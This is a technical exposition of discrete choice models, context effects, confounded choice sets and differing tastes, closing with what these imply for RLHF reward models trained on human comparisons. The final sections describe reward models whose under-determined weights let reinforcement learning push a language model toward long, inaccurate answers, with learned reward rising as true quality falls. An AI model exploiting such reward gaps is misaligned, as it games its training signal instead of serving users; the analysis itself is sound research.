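Suppose sugar is the only feature, customers' weights on it have mean 0.6 and variance 1, and each customer sees four lemonades whose sugar levels have variance 2. Then θ = 0.2 and A = 0.67. Customers with sweeter menus appear to care more about sugar, but only because the staff gave sweeter menus to people who like it. The formula is exact for a customer with the average taste among those who see a given menu. It only approximates the group's choices, because people with the same menu still differ a little in taste.

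Similarly, the parameter u_ik in a CDM may be the effect of option k on the utility of option i, or it may arise because people who are offered k tend to like i.

### Weights and covariates

If the analyst knows who the cat people are, two methods can correct the pet data. The first weights each choice by one divided by the probability that a person of that type would face that set. Without the fish, cat people get a weight of 4/3 and dog people a weight of 4. With the fish, the weights are swapped. After weighting, cat people make up a quarter of the data for each set, and the dog's share is 5/8 in both.

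Weighting assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the choice set does not depend on preferences. It also assumes that everyone has some chance of facing every set. If cat people never saw the fish, we could not use weighting to learn what they would choose when it was available.

The other method includes people's characteristics, or covariates, in the utility function. In the pet data, the odds are then 3 to 1 against the dog for cat people and 3 to 1 in its favour for dog people, with or without the fish. The method predicts both individual choices and averages, but the covariates must capture every relevant difference in preferences, and the utility function must have the right form.

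Weighting is more promising when a recommender system chose the options and the analyst has the information the system used. When people find options by browsing, their age and gender are unlikely to explain either what they saw or what they wanted. Combining the two methods gives the right average choice probabilities if either method's assumptions hold, but it makes the estimates noisier.

Sometimes choice sets reveal enough about people to group them. In the YooChoose online shopping dataset, Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson grouped shoppers by the products they had viewed and fitted a separate logit to each group. This described purchases much better than a mixture of logits that inferred the groups from purchases alone. The method can't make predictions for a shopper whose browsing the analyst hasn't seen.

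### Commuters and hotel guests

Seshadri and colleagues used a CDM to test IIA on 5,029 commutes and 3,157 shopping trips from a San Francisco area survey, and rejected IIA with p = 10⁻⁷. The data also contain violations of *regularity*, the rule that adding an option never raises another option's share. The share of commuters who drove alone was 72% when the recorded choice set had four forms of motor transport, and 83% when it also had cycling.

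As with the microwave ovens, differing tastes alone can't explain this if everyone has the same chance of facing each set. But the survey didn't assign these sets at random. The researchers who prepared the data worked out which options each respondent had. They included walking if the destination was less than four miles away, and driving if the respondent had a licence and the household had a car. These facts are probably related to how people like to travel.

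Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson therefore measured how much context effects improved the fit before and after adding covariates. They used a CDM for the San Francisco data and an LCL for Expedia's hotel searches.

| Data | Gain in log-likelihood from context, without covariates | With covariates | Published p-value with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutes | 85 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Shopping trips | 96 | 29 | 0.36 |
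| Expedia | 2,345 | 2,294 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |

They conclude that confounding explains the San Francisco results better than context does. The commuting data support this less strongly than the reported p-value suggests, because that p-value corresponds to about 29 degrees of freedom. With six ways to travel, a CDM has only 24 more free parameters than a plain logit, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. The same correction lowers the p-value for shopping trips to about 0.15. The covariates still remove about three quarters of the apparent context effect on commuting, and the rest may be a real effect or a difference in preferences that the covariates missed.

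For Expedia, the covariates barely change the result. They describe the search, such as the number of adults and children and the length of the stay, and give little information about someone's taste in hotels. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson call this test inconclusive and also try weighting, which makes the estimated dislike of high prices much weaker. They attribute this to Expedia already showing people hotels that suit them, so that many simply take the cheapest. Among random hotels, people would have more reason to pay for a better location or more stars.

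Weighting also shrinks the context effects on the price weight, but doesn't eliminate them. The LCL's advantage over a plain logit falls from 2,345 to 1,883. The remaining advantage might be due to confounding if the search details don't capture everything that shaped the results. Guests can filter hotels by stars or reviews, and Tomlinson and Benson note that it is unclear whether the data include filtered searches. People who filter for five stars probably aren't looking for a bargain, which could explain why guests who saw hotels with more stars minded high prices less.

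### Random sushi and made-to-order cars

The sushi survey avoids this problem, because each respondent ranked ten kinds of sushi drawn at random from 100. Respondents who saw lists with oilier sushi showed a stronger aversion to oily sushi. When this is the only context effect in the model, its estimate is −0.26, with p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Tomlinson and Benson suggest that the effect is causal and may be an example of the similarity effect.

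Random lists rule out confounding, but an estimated context effect could still come from nonlinear utility. If people dislike each additional step in oiliness more than the one before, this may appear as an effect of the list's oiliness in a model with linear utility. An analyst could add squared oiliness as a feature and check whether the context effect remains.

In the survey of alternative-fuel cars, by contrast, the largest context effects include those of trucks, vans and station wagons on their own weights, at 1.06, 0.94 and 0.88. People appeared to like trucks more when more trucks were on offer, even though the base weight on trucks was negative. Taken at face value, these positive entries on the diagonal of A would suggest asymmetric dominance.

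Because the diagonal effects were unusually strong, Tomlinson and Benson checked the original description of the survey and found a simpler explanation. The survey's designers had asked each household what vehicle it intended to buy next, and then offered hypothetical vehicles with similar body types and prices. Households that wanted trucks therefore saw more trucks, just as customers who liked sugar got sweeter menus from the café's staff. An influential earlier paper that used the data hadn't mentioned this. Tomlinson and Benson suggest using the LCL to detect such targeting in other datasets.

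### When tastes differ

Even if choice sets are random, people may want different things, as raters of chatbot answers do. A mixed logit represents such a population as a weighted average of plain logits:

Pr(i, C) = Σ_m π_m · exp(θ_mᵀx_i) / Σ_{j∈C} exp(θ_mᵀx_j)

Here π_m is the share of people of type m, and θ_m is their list of weights. Types can also vary continuously.

Suppose half of the café's customers have a weight of 0.2 on sugar and the other half have a weight of 1.8. The café observes choices from two pairs of lemonades, one with 0 and 1 spoonfuls of sugar and the other with 0 and 4, and fits an LCL.

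| Spoonfuls | True share choosing the sweeter | Weight implied by that share | Share under the fitted LCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 70% | 0.87 | 70% |
| 0 and 4 | 84% | 0.42 | 84% |
| 3 and 4 | 70% | 0.87 | 50% |

The difference in sugar is four times as large in the second pair as in the first, but the population's log-odds are only about twice as large, because nearly everyone who loves sugar already chooses the sweeter lemonade. The implied weight on sugar therefore falls, and because the second pair also has a higher mean sugar content, the LCL fits this fall as a context effect. Its unique solution is θ = 1.01 and A = −0.30, even though no customer's weight on sugar changes.

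The third pair reveals the error because a mixed logit that is linear in the features depends only on the differences between options. Adding the same amount of sugar to both lemonades therefore leaves its shares unchanged. Under an LCL, the added sugar changes the mean and so usually changes the shares. The same objection applies to the sushi result, because differing tastes could create a negative effect if oilier lists also varied more in oiliness.

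This test doesn't rule out curvature, since a curved utility also responds to the shift. The earlier test for curvature, which changes a third option, doesn't rule out differing tastes. So people with different ideal sweetness levels could produce changes in both tests.

When the choice sets are random, regularity is a stronger test, and the choices of the diner from the restaurant example would fail it. When only Steak Deluxe and Château Caviar are available, the diner chooses Steak Deluxe 12% of the time. Adding Quick Taco lowers the mean price, so the diner gives more weight to speed and less to wine, and chooses Steak Deluxe 56% of the time.

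### How much can a mixed logit imitate?

Tomlinson and Benson also compare the LCL with a mixed logit. On the sushi data, the LCL has a log-likelihood 48 higher than a plain logit, while a mixed logit with six types has one 28 higher. The LCL adds 36 parameters and the mixed logit adds 35, so the comparison supports a context effect.

The designers of the alternative-fuel car study built the choice sets around people's wishes, which can confound context effects with preferences. The gains on these data are 660 and 92, which look like even clearer evidence for context but could come from this confounding. Comparing an LCL with a mixed logit can't detect it, because a mixed logit assumes that every type faces the same sets.

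The comparison can also miss differences in taste that the mixed logit is too rigid to represent. Chang, Narita and Saito (2023), in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, work out when this happens. They consider all random utility models, in which each person ranks the options and picks the highest-ranked one available. Any mix of rankings is allowed. Their theorem covers a broad class of models with varying weights. For mixed logits, it says:

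**Mixed logits can approximate every random utility model arbitrarily closely, across all pairs and triples, if and only if the feature vectors of all the options are affinely independent.**

If the options' vectors are affinely independent, then for any ranking of the options, some list of weights produces it. Multiplying those weights by a large number makes the noise negligible, so a person with the multiplied weights almost always chooses the highest-ranked option available. A mixture of such people in the right proportions can approximate any random utility model.

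Otherwise, some rankings are impossible. With lemonades of 0, 2 and 4 spoonfuls of sugar, no weight on sugar can make the middle one the favourite. Its share in a logit is at most a third, so its share in any mixture of logits is too. Adding squared sugar as a second feature removes this limit, because the three points then form a triangle. Giving each lemonade its own additional score could match the shares in the triple, but could not match every random utility model across the pairs and the triple together.

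The approximation theorem uses affine independence differently from the identifiability conditions. The weights of a plain logit can be recovered from one choice set if it contains d + 1 affinely independent options, even if it also contains others. The approximation theorem requires *all* the options to be affinely independent, so there can be at most d + 1 of them. The four restaurants satisfy this requirement. Adding a fifth restaurant with average features made the LCL identifiable, but a mixed logit with the same three features can then no longer approximate every random utility model. Chang and colleagues state that their theorem is not about recovering parameters.

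Real applications often fail the condition. The 2026 version of *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* considers four DVDs with two features and finds that a linear mixed logit cannot closely approximate half of the possible rankings. In the 2023 version's example of four fishing sites, the predicted probabilities were sometimes wrong by more than 70 percentage points. The sushi data, with 100 kinds of sushi and six features, fail the condition by a wide margin. The mixed logit may therefore have been unable to represent differing tastes, so the LCL's better fit to these data doesn't rule them out.

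### A test for differing tastes

Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) tried to test for such differences directly in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*. They showed people a picture of a food and asked which of three or four other foods was most similar to it. In one survey, 207 people answered questions designed to produce context effects, and each person saw a randomly assigned version of each question. A second survey used randomly chosen foods.

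In the clearest example, two of the three options were a kiwi and a raspberry. More people chose the kiwi when the third option was a strawberry, and more chose the raspberry when the third option was a pear. A classical test rejected IIA in both surveys, with p-values of 0.000015 and 0.00002. The departures from IIA were about 14% as large as the typical variation in similarity scores, for both the designed and the random questions.

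Differing tastes could explain the fruit example. If some people look for red fruit and others for green, adding a strawberry takes choices mainly from the raspberry, and adding a pear takes them mainly from the kiwi. Corrêa and colleagues therefore tested whether the 148 people who answered the random questions with four options behaved like a single population. They calculated how unusual each person's answers were and compared the most unusual person with the least unusual. The test rejected a single population at p = 0.0315, but p rose to 0.27 after they removed one outlier. They concluded that the population was fairly homogeneous and that the violations probably came from context.

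A p-value of 0.27 doesn't establish that people are alike, and the test is better at finding one odd respondent than two large groups. If half of the respondents choose the first of two foods 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, the overall split is 50–50. Every answer is then equally unusual, so the test doesn't detect the difference between the groups.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It uses pairwise choices between foods and pairwise judgements of image similarity to test whether each option can have a single score that determines how often it wins. Violations of this assumption looked substantial when the analysis treated everyone as the same person, but largely disappeared when it allowed people to differ. The experiments did not vary a third option, so they don't directly test the fruit example, but they suggest that judgements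 of similarity can differ enough between people to matter.

### Options that nobody noticed

Even with random assignment, a violation of regularity could also occur because some people don't see every option. Suppose every visitor to a pet shop likes cats and dogs equally, but the fish tank hides the cats from 40% of them. Half of the visitors choose a dog without the tank, and 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 = 70% choose one with it. These are the same shares as in the example with cat people and dog people.

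This time the fish does cause more people to choose a dog, so a CDM would correctly predict what happens if the shop installs the tank for everyone. But the tank changes only which animals people consider, not their preferences. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) points out that attention alone can explain any choice data, because each person might notice only one option and choose it.

Recorded choice sets can also be too large. Many guests probably don't read to the end of Expedia's longer lists, but the LCL uses the mean features of the full list, which may differ a lot from those of the hotels a guest considered. The estimated A then describes responses to a context that the guest never saw.

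According to *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026), methods for separating preferences from consideration have typically had to restrict preferences, consideration, or the variation in the data. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019) use repeated choices in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*. A shopper who buys only two brands of cereal over many weeks probably considers only those two.

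The theorem requires each person to make at least three choices from the same hidden set. Given that set, the choices must be independent of each other, and every option in it must have some chance of being chosen. The choice probabilities from one hidden set also can't be a weighted sum of those from the others. The theorem allows people's preferences to be related to their hidden sets. In data on American households' cereal purchases, ignoring the hidden sets biased estimates of how strongly demand responds to price.

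*Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) examines what an analyst can learn from the overall shares alone when a population contains hidden types. Its main condition is that we can match each type with a different option that the type might choose. The pet shop satisfies this, because we can match visitors who miss the cats with the dog and the other visitors with the cat. If we know that visitors who see both animals choose each half the time, the dog's 70% share implies that 40% of visitors miss the cats. But we can infer how those who see both choose from the even split without the tank only if the fish doesn't change anyone's preferences, which is what the analyst wants to find out.

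## What follows for reward models trained on human comparisons?

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The developer fine-tunes a language model on good examples, then trains a reward model on human comparisons. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards high-reward responses, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

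For each comparison, a rater reads a prompt x and two or more responses to it, and marks the best one. The responses are the choice set. If the rater prefers response y₁ to y₂, the training loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the reward and σ turns log-odds into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood. A reward gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13. In many reward models, the last layer is a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers compute. If we hold those features fixed, the last layer is a conditional logit, and the conditions for recovering its weights apply.

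### A separate constant for every prompt

The loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. A developer could add 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtract 40 from the reward of every response to another without changing any predicted choice.

These constants don't matter for training the language model. Raheja and Pochhi give the formula for the best policy under the penalty:

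π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the language model before reinforcement learning, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies the exponential and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on a similar cancellation. It writes the reward as β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x), and the last term cancels in every comparison.

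The constants do matter if a developer compares rewards across prompts, for example to find the questions that a chatbot answers worst. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's reward with a program's. The network still produces both rewards. Features that poems and code share can help, because a weight learned from poems also applies to code, but any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt remains unknown.

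### What a prompt can change

A prompt may affect how much raters care about the features of a response. The rows of the linear context logit's design matrix show which of these effects we can recover.

Suppose the prompt has m features, p, and response i has k features, q_i. The full feature vector is x_i = (p, q_i). All responses in a choice set answer the same prompt, so the mean feature vector is x_C = (p, q_C) and the difference is x_i − x_C = (0, q_i − q_C), which starts with m zeros. The row for this response is

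[p; q_C; 1] ⊗ (0, q_i − q_C)

Each block of the row is one entry of the first vector times the second vector, so every block starts with m zeros. These zeros are in the columns for the prompt features' own weights and for all context effects on those weights, so no data can recover these parameters. The other entries include each prompt feature times q_i − q_C, in the columns for the prompt's effects on the response features' weights.

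**At most k(m + k + 1) of the model's (m + k)(m + k + 1) parameters are recoverable, and the data determine all of these exactly when the vectors [p; q_C; 1] ⊗ (q_i − q_C) span k(m + k + 1) dimensions.**

For example, suppose the only prompt feature is 1 for a technical question and 0 for a casual one, and the only response feature is length in hundreds of words. Three of the six parameters are then recoverable, and three pairs are enough to recover them.

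| Question | Lengths on offer | Mean length | Raters choosing the longer | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 1 and 3 | 2 | 60% | 0.2 |
| Technical | 1 and 3 | 2 | 77% | 0.6 |
| Casual | 3 and 5 | 4 | 40% | −0.2 |

The first two rows show that a technical question raises the weight on length by 0.4. The first and third rows show that each extra hundred words of mean length lowers the weight by 0.2, so the base weight is 0.6.

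An ordinary reward model can represent the effect of the question, because 0.4 times the length of an answer to a technical question is part of that answer's own score. With pairs, it can also represent the effect of the mean length, as diminishing returns to length. It can't represent the antisymmetric part of the context effects among response features.

Language models tend to write longer answers to technical questions. Suppose the data contain only casual questions with answers of lengths 1 and 3, and technical questions with answers of lengths 3 and 5. Under the parameters above, 60% of raters choose the longer answer in both cases. The developer can't tell whether question type and mean length both matter but cancel out, or whether neither matters. Asking one of the language models to be brief would separate the two effects, because raters would then see short answers to technical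 questions too.

### How developers collect comparisons

Many datasets consist of pairs. Chatbot Arena, for example, shows two answers at a time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants saw two responses side by side and chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". When ten of them repeated some of their judgements three days later, they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) used larger sets. Each judge ranked four anonymous responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. On the 20 items that several people ranked, they agreed on about 48% of the pairs, roughly what random rankings would give.

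*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that real datasets typically contain only one comparison between any two responses to a prompt. The developer therefore doesn't observe the share of raters who prefer one response to the other, and has to infer it from comparisons of other responses with similar features. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, with one label per pair, an unconstrained fit would push reward gaps towards infinity. They say the smoothness of neural networks keeps the gaps finite. So, as with a ridge penalty, a finite reward estimate is not evidence that the data determine the reward.

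For a small set of features, collecting enough comparisons is usually easier than ensuring that they vary in the right ways. Ten prompt features and 20 response features require at least 620 different pairs. However, no number of pairs can distinguish a symmetric context effect from curved utility.

### When a ranking becomes six pairs

A ranking of four responses implies six pairwise preferences, and a developer can use these in a Bradley-Terry loss as if raters had made six separate comparisons. This is harmless if the ranking follows the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of logit choices, first from the full list and then from the remaining responses. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a proof that, under this model, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the pairs targets the same parameters as fitting the full rankings.

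That proof relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If context matters, splitting the ranking into pairs loses information because it discards the choice set the rater saw. Suppose raters with the parameters above rank answers of 1, 2, 3 and 4 hundred words to a casual question, keeping all four in view. The mean length is 2.5, so all six pairs imply a weight on length of 0.1. But a developer who has only the pairs will calculate a mean for each one, ranging from 1.5 to 3.5. Since the weight is the same at each mean, the developer will conclude that mean length has no effect on it.

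The original data support no conclusion about that effect, because they contain only one choice set and therefore one mean. The design matrix for the response feature has rank 1 before the split and rank 2 afterwards. Splitting makes the parameters look identifiable and produces a precise estimate of zero for the context effect, whose true value is −0.2.

With more lists, the error shrinks but doesn't disappear. For example, a second list with answers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 hundred words has a mean of 4.5, so its weight is −0.3. Both lists contain answers of 3 and 4 hundred words. Raters prefer the longer of these 52% of the time in the first list and 43% in the second, but once the lists are split into pairs, records of this comparison look the same whichever list they came from. Fitting the model to all 12 pairs gives a context effect of about −0.17.

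Splitting rankings into pairs can also hide circular preferences. The florist's customers had circular preferences when they saw two bouquets at a time but were indifferent when they saw all three, so every pair taken from rankings of the three would split 50/50. *Modeling heterogeneity in ranked responses by nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2011) notes that a person's separate comparisons can form a circle, which is impossible within a single ranking.

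The remedy is to store the whole list of responses with every judgement. Even then, the context of a ranking is ambiguous, because raters may stop thinking about a response once they have placed it. The context would shrink from four responses to three to two as they work down the list. Asking only for the best response avoids this.

### Raters who want different things

Raheja and Pochhi write that pairwise preferences can't identify hidden types of rater, and credit the result to "Qin et al." The title in their reference list is *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, which is by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025). That paper's lemma concerns infinitely many raters who each make one comparison and have linear rewards with different weights. The proof uses the earlier example of two equal groups with exactly opposite tastes, which cancel out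 in every comparison.

The problem also arises when raters are not evenly split. The logistic curve is symmetric, so a rater with weights w and a rater with weights −w together contribute the same as two raters who choose at random. Suppose 60% of raters like long answers and 40% dislike them equally strongly. With one comparison per rater, we can't distinguish this population from one in which 20% like long answers and 80% don't care about length. In general, we can learn from such data only how many more raters have weights w than −w.

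Pairs can still identify a finite number of types when no type is indifferent and no two are exactly opposite, as in the theorem by Li and colleagues on mixtures of logits. The counterexamples here rely on indifferent or opposite types, so the lemma doesn't show that pairs always fail.

When raters choose among three responses, opposite tastes no longer cancel out. Suppose the answers have lengths of 1, 2 and 3, and half the raters put a weight of 1 on length while the other half put −1. The middle answer gets 24% of the choices, compared with 33% if everyone is indifferent. Fox and colleagues proved in 2012, in a theorem restated by Chidambaram and colleagues, that one choice per rater from three or more options identifies the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the features vary freely in a region around zero, that tastes be unrelated to the features shown, and that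 the distribution not have very heavy tails. It also assumes linear rewards, and without that assumption a shared liking for extreme lengths could also lower the middle answer's share.

Alternatively, each rater can make many comparisons. The condition for recovering one rater's weights is then the same as for a plain logit. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons per rater must grow with the number of reward parameters, which is impractical for a large model.

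Researchers tested the value of a third option using simulated users, who each made one choice and had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Their algorithm sorted the users into types and trained a language model for each type.

| Training data | First opposite type | Second opposite type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices from pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Choices from triples | 58% | 58% | 63% |
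| Types known in advance | 76% | 77% | 71% |

The percentages show how often the best model for each type ranked responses correctly. Triples improved the results for the opposite types, but they were still far below what was possible with known types.

A 50% split can have other causes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish lasting disagreement between raters, momentary noise, and cases where a rater has no preference but the interface forces a choice. They prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference. Asking the same rater twice shows how much of the disagreement is lasting. If two different raters disagree 50% of the time and raters contradict their own earlier answers 32% of the time, lasting disagreement is twice the difference between these rates, or 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Letting raters say they have no preference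 reveals the ties.

These ambiguities affect what a developer optimizes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that when raters differ, anonymous comparisons can't reveal even the average reward. DPO instead favours responses with a high Borda count, which measures how often a response would beat a randomly chosen alternative. A response's rank can therefore depend on which alternatives the developer collected.

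### Rewards that rise and fall together

People who like one response may tend to like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) represents this with a probit model, in which the utilities of n items follow a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariances Σ. For reward models, each item is a prompt-response pair.

Suppose A₁ and A₂ are near-copies and B is different. All three have the same mean utility and variance, and B's utility is independent of the other two.

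| Correlation between A₁ and A₂ | Every pair | A₁, A₂ and B when all three are on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 0.8 | 50%, 50% | 29%, 29%, 43% |
| Almost 1 | 50%, 50% | 25%, 25%, 50% |

The choice probabilities for each pair are the same in every row. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for any probit model with at least three items, whatever its means, infinitely many others give the same probabilities for every pair. Counting equations makes this plausible. After fixing the zero point and the scale, the model has n − 1 free means and n(n − 1)/2 − 1 free covariances. Each pair gives one equation, so there are only n(n − 1)/2 equations, n − 2 fewer than the number of free parameters.

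Best-of-three choices supply the information that pairwise choices lack. The proof uses the probabilities of all six rankings of three items, which an analyst can calculate by combining best-of-three choices with pairwise ones. (With only three items, the best-of-three shares alone would give two equations for four unknowns.) Once the zero point is fixed, the three utilities lie in a plane, and the six rankings correspond to six wedges of that plane. If the analyst rescales the plane so that the distribution is round, each pairwise probability gives the distance from the mean to one of the lines between the wedges. The ranking probabilities then give the angles between the lines, and the distances and angles together determine μ and Σ. With more than three items, the analyst solves each triple and uses the pairs that triples share to put the solutions on a common scale.

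The number of observations needed for accuracy ε grows roughly as n²/ε². Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, because every two items must appear together often enough to reveal their correlation. Almost every item in a reward model's training data is unique, so this is a serious limit unless features let items share parameters. Their upper bound on the number of observations also contains the factor γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the smallest probability of any ranking of three items, so halving γ multiplies the bound by almost 17 million. The real requirement may be much lower.

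In the experiments, the models were given a person's ranking of four items and predicted which of two other items that person preferred. On one simulated dataset with equal means and strong correlations, a probit model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while a logit and a probit trained on pairs were both right 50% of the time. The advantage was small on real data. For ten kinds of sushi that everyone had ranked, the best-of-three probit was right 68% of the time, the logit 66% and the other probit 65%. On most of the film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens, the best-of-three probit did no better than the logit. None of the datasets contained AI responses.

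Correlations can change a decision even when the average scores predict individual choices well. With the logit, the best menu of two kinds of sushi was fatty tuna and tuna, which tend to please the same people. With the best-of-three probit, it was tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion. More people found their favourite on the second menu.

### Close, or just hard to tell apart?

In Xing's model of limited attention, raters may also split 50-50 because they failed to notice a large difference between two answers, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent one. The log-odds are η + β(R_i − R_j), and comparisons alone can't separate the default tendency η, the attention β and the difference in value R_i − R_j.

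Even if the developer knows β, low attention increases the number of labels needed. Suppose one of two responses is better by exactly 1 and the developer wants to identify it with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's lower bound is four labels when β = 1 and 325 when β = 0.1. Dividing attention by ten raises this minimum almost a hundredfold, so fewer, more careful judgements may be more informative than many hasty ones.

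No consistency test can detect some defaults. If raters add a bonus b_i to each response for looking confident or being well formatted, the log-odds of choosing one response over another are the difference between their scores, βR_i + b_i. These preferences contain no cycles, and a Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly but learns the bonus as part of the reward.

Log-odds also don't measure how much an improvement matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* compares a pair of responses that differ only by an obvious spelling mistake with a pair in which one response contains dangerous medical advice. Nearly all raters choose the better response in each pair, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs the same reward gap.

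Kaufmann and colleagues try to infer the strength of preferences from signals such as response times. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger reward gaps. On simulated data, it matched a Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. In their analysis, a comparison's strength s(a, b) = u(a) − u(b) has no free constant, because swapping the responses must reverse its sign. The rewards themselves have the same free constant as in a Bradley-Terry model, and comparing poems with code remains difficult. Limited attention could also cause errors, since a rater who skims both answers will be quick too.

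### Do raters of AI outputs show context effects?

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It uses 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models to test whether votes between related models are more one-sided than each model's single Bradley-Terry score implies. For instance, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against the same other models.

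Bakshi and colleagues multiply the log-odds between related models by a factor k, with k = 1 for unrelated ones.

| Relation between the two models | k, votes from 2023–24 | k, votes from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.17 |

A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted 70% to 76%. The newer dataset is much smaller, and its three factors are significant jointly (p = 0.004) but not clearly significant individually. The pattern held under different treatments of ties, prompts and timing. In the 2025 data, similarity of wording predicted one-sided votes so well that knowing which models were related added almost nothing.

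One explanation is that raters compare near-copies on the few details that differ, much as in Bower and Balzano's model of salient features. Another is that raters disagree about qualities that related models share, and those disagreements cancel out when two related models are compared. Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena data can't distinguish between these explanations. Limited attention would produce the opposite pattern, because votes should split closer to 50% when two models are hard to tell apart.

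The result is evidence against a single score per model, but it doesn't directly show that a third response changes anyone's preferences, because Arena voters see only two. It also doesn't support the linear context logit in particular. Under that logit, the log-odds for pairs with the same mean depend only on the weighted difference in features, however similar the responses are otherwise. Arena also scores each model across many prompts, while a reward model scores a response to a given prompt. Bakshi and colleagues therefore present the consequences for reward models as a hypothesis.

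They did test sets of three answers, but with language models as judges. When they pooled the choices over prompts, adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mainly from the answer it copied and shifted the log-odds by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). Within individual prompts, the shift was smaller and clear for only two of the four judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also tests AI judges, by checking whether their preference between two responses reverses when a third response is replaced with a different one.

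Other recent work with human raters studies context in a broader sense. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares ratings for prompts that make the same request in different words, and *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tests whether annotators notice when someone secretly swaps their recorded preference. Neither paper varies which other responses the raters see. No one appears to have published the direct experiment, in which human raters choose between the same two AI responses with and without a randomly assigned third.

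The experiment would be simple, but it might have to be large. If people choose A and B about equally often, detecting a shift of 0.10 80% of the time takes about 6,300 choices of A or B in each group. About 54 per group would be enough to detect a shift as large as the one in the microwave oven experiment.

The case for adding an antisymmetric term to reward models is also weak so far. Xing found only slightly more cyclic variation in Arena votes than chance would produce. Bakshi and colleagues report that general preference models and blade-chest models, which both have such a term, barely improved predictions of held-out Arena votes. Their own correction, which has four to six parameters, predicted held-out votes better than plain scores did, mostly because it modelled ties, but it barely changed the leaderboard order. These tests used one set of parameters for all of a language model's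 answers, so a term computed from the text of individual responses might do better.

### Does a reward model need unique parameters?

If a developer uses a reward model only to predict which response people prefer, it doesn't matter whether other weights would fit the data equally well, as long as the new responses differ from each other only in ways that responses in the training comparisons did.

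The rank conditions apply only to a neural network's last layer, with its features held fixed. When the network also learns its features, the last-layer weights are not unique, since the network could double a feature and halve its weight. Even with fixed features, the conditions are hard to meet. With 4,096 features, a plain logit needs 4,096 independent differences between responses, but a linear context logit has almost 16.8 million parameters and needs at least that many different pairs.

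Yet learning the features can't make up for missing comparisons. If several settings of the last-layer weights fit the data with the features held fixed, at least as many reward functions fit when the features can also change. So if the data don't determine the reward of a new response with fixed features, they don't determine it for the whole network either, although the network's architecture or training method may happen to favor the right value.

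Suppose that in every training pair, one answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, and 73% of raters prefer it. The data determine only the sum of the weights on accuracy and length. This becomes a practical problem in reinforcement learning, which searches for responses with high rewards, because those responses may be unlike any that raters compared.

| Weights on accuracy and length | Training pairs | Reward of a short, accurate answer (1, 0) | Reward of a long, inaccurate answer (0, 3) |
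|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 73% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 73% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 73% | 0 | 3 |

All three reward models predict held-out comparisons from the same source equally well. A ridge penalty would select the middle one, and reinforcement learning would then push the language model towards long, inaccurate answers. Comparisons in which the shorter answer is more accurate would show which of the three is correct.

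Raheja and Pochhi report that language models trained on preferences systematically write longer responses. They also report that as training continues, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward peaks and then falls. Raters favour longer responses even when quality is equal, and a reward model with perfectly identified weights would learn that preference too, so missing comparisons need not be the main cause of the extra length.

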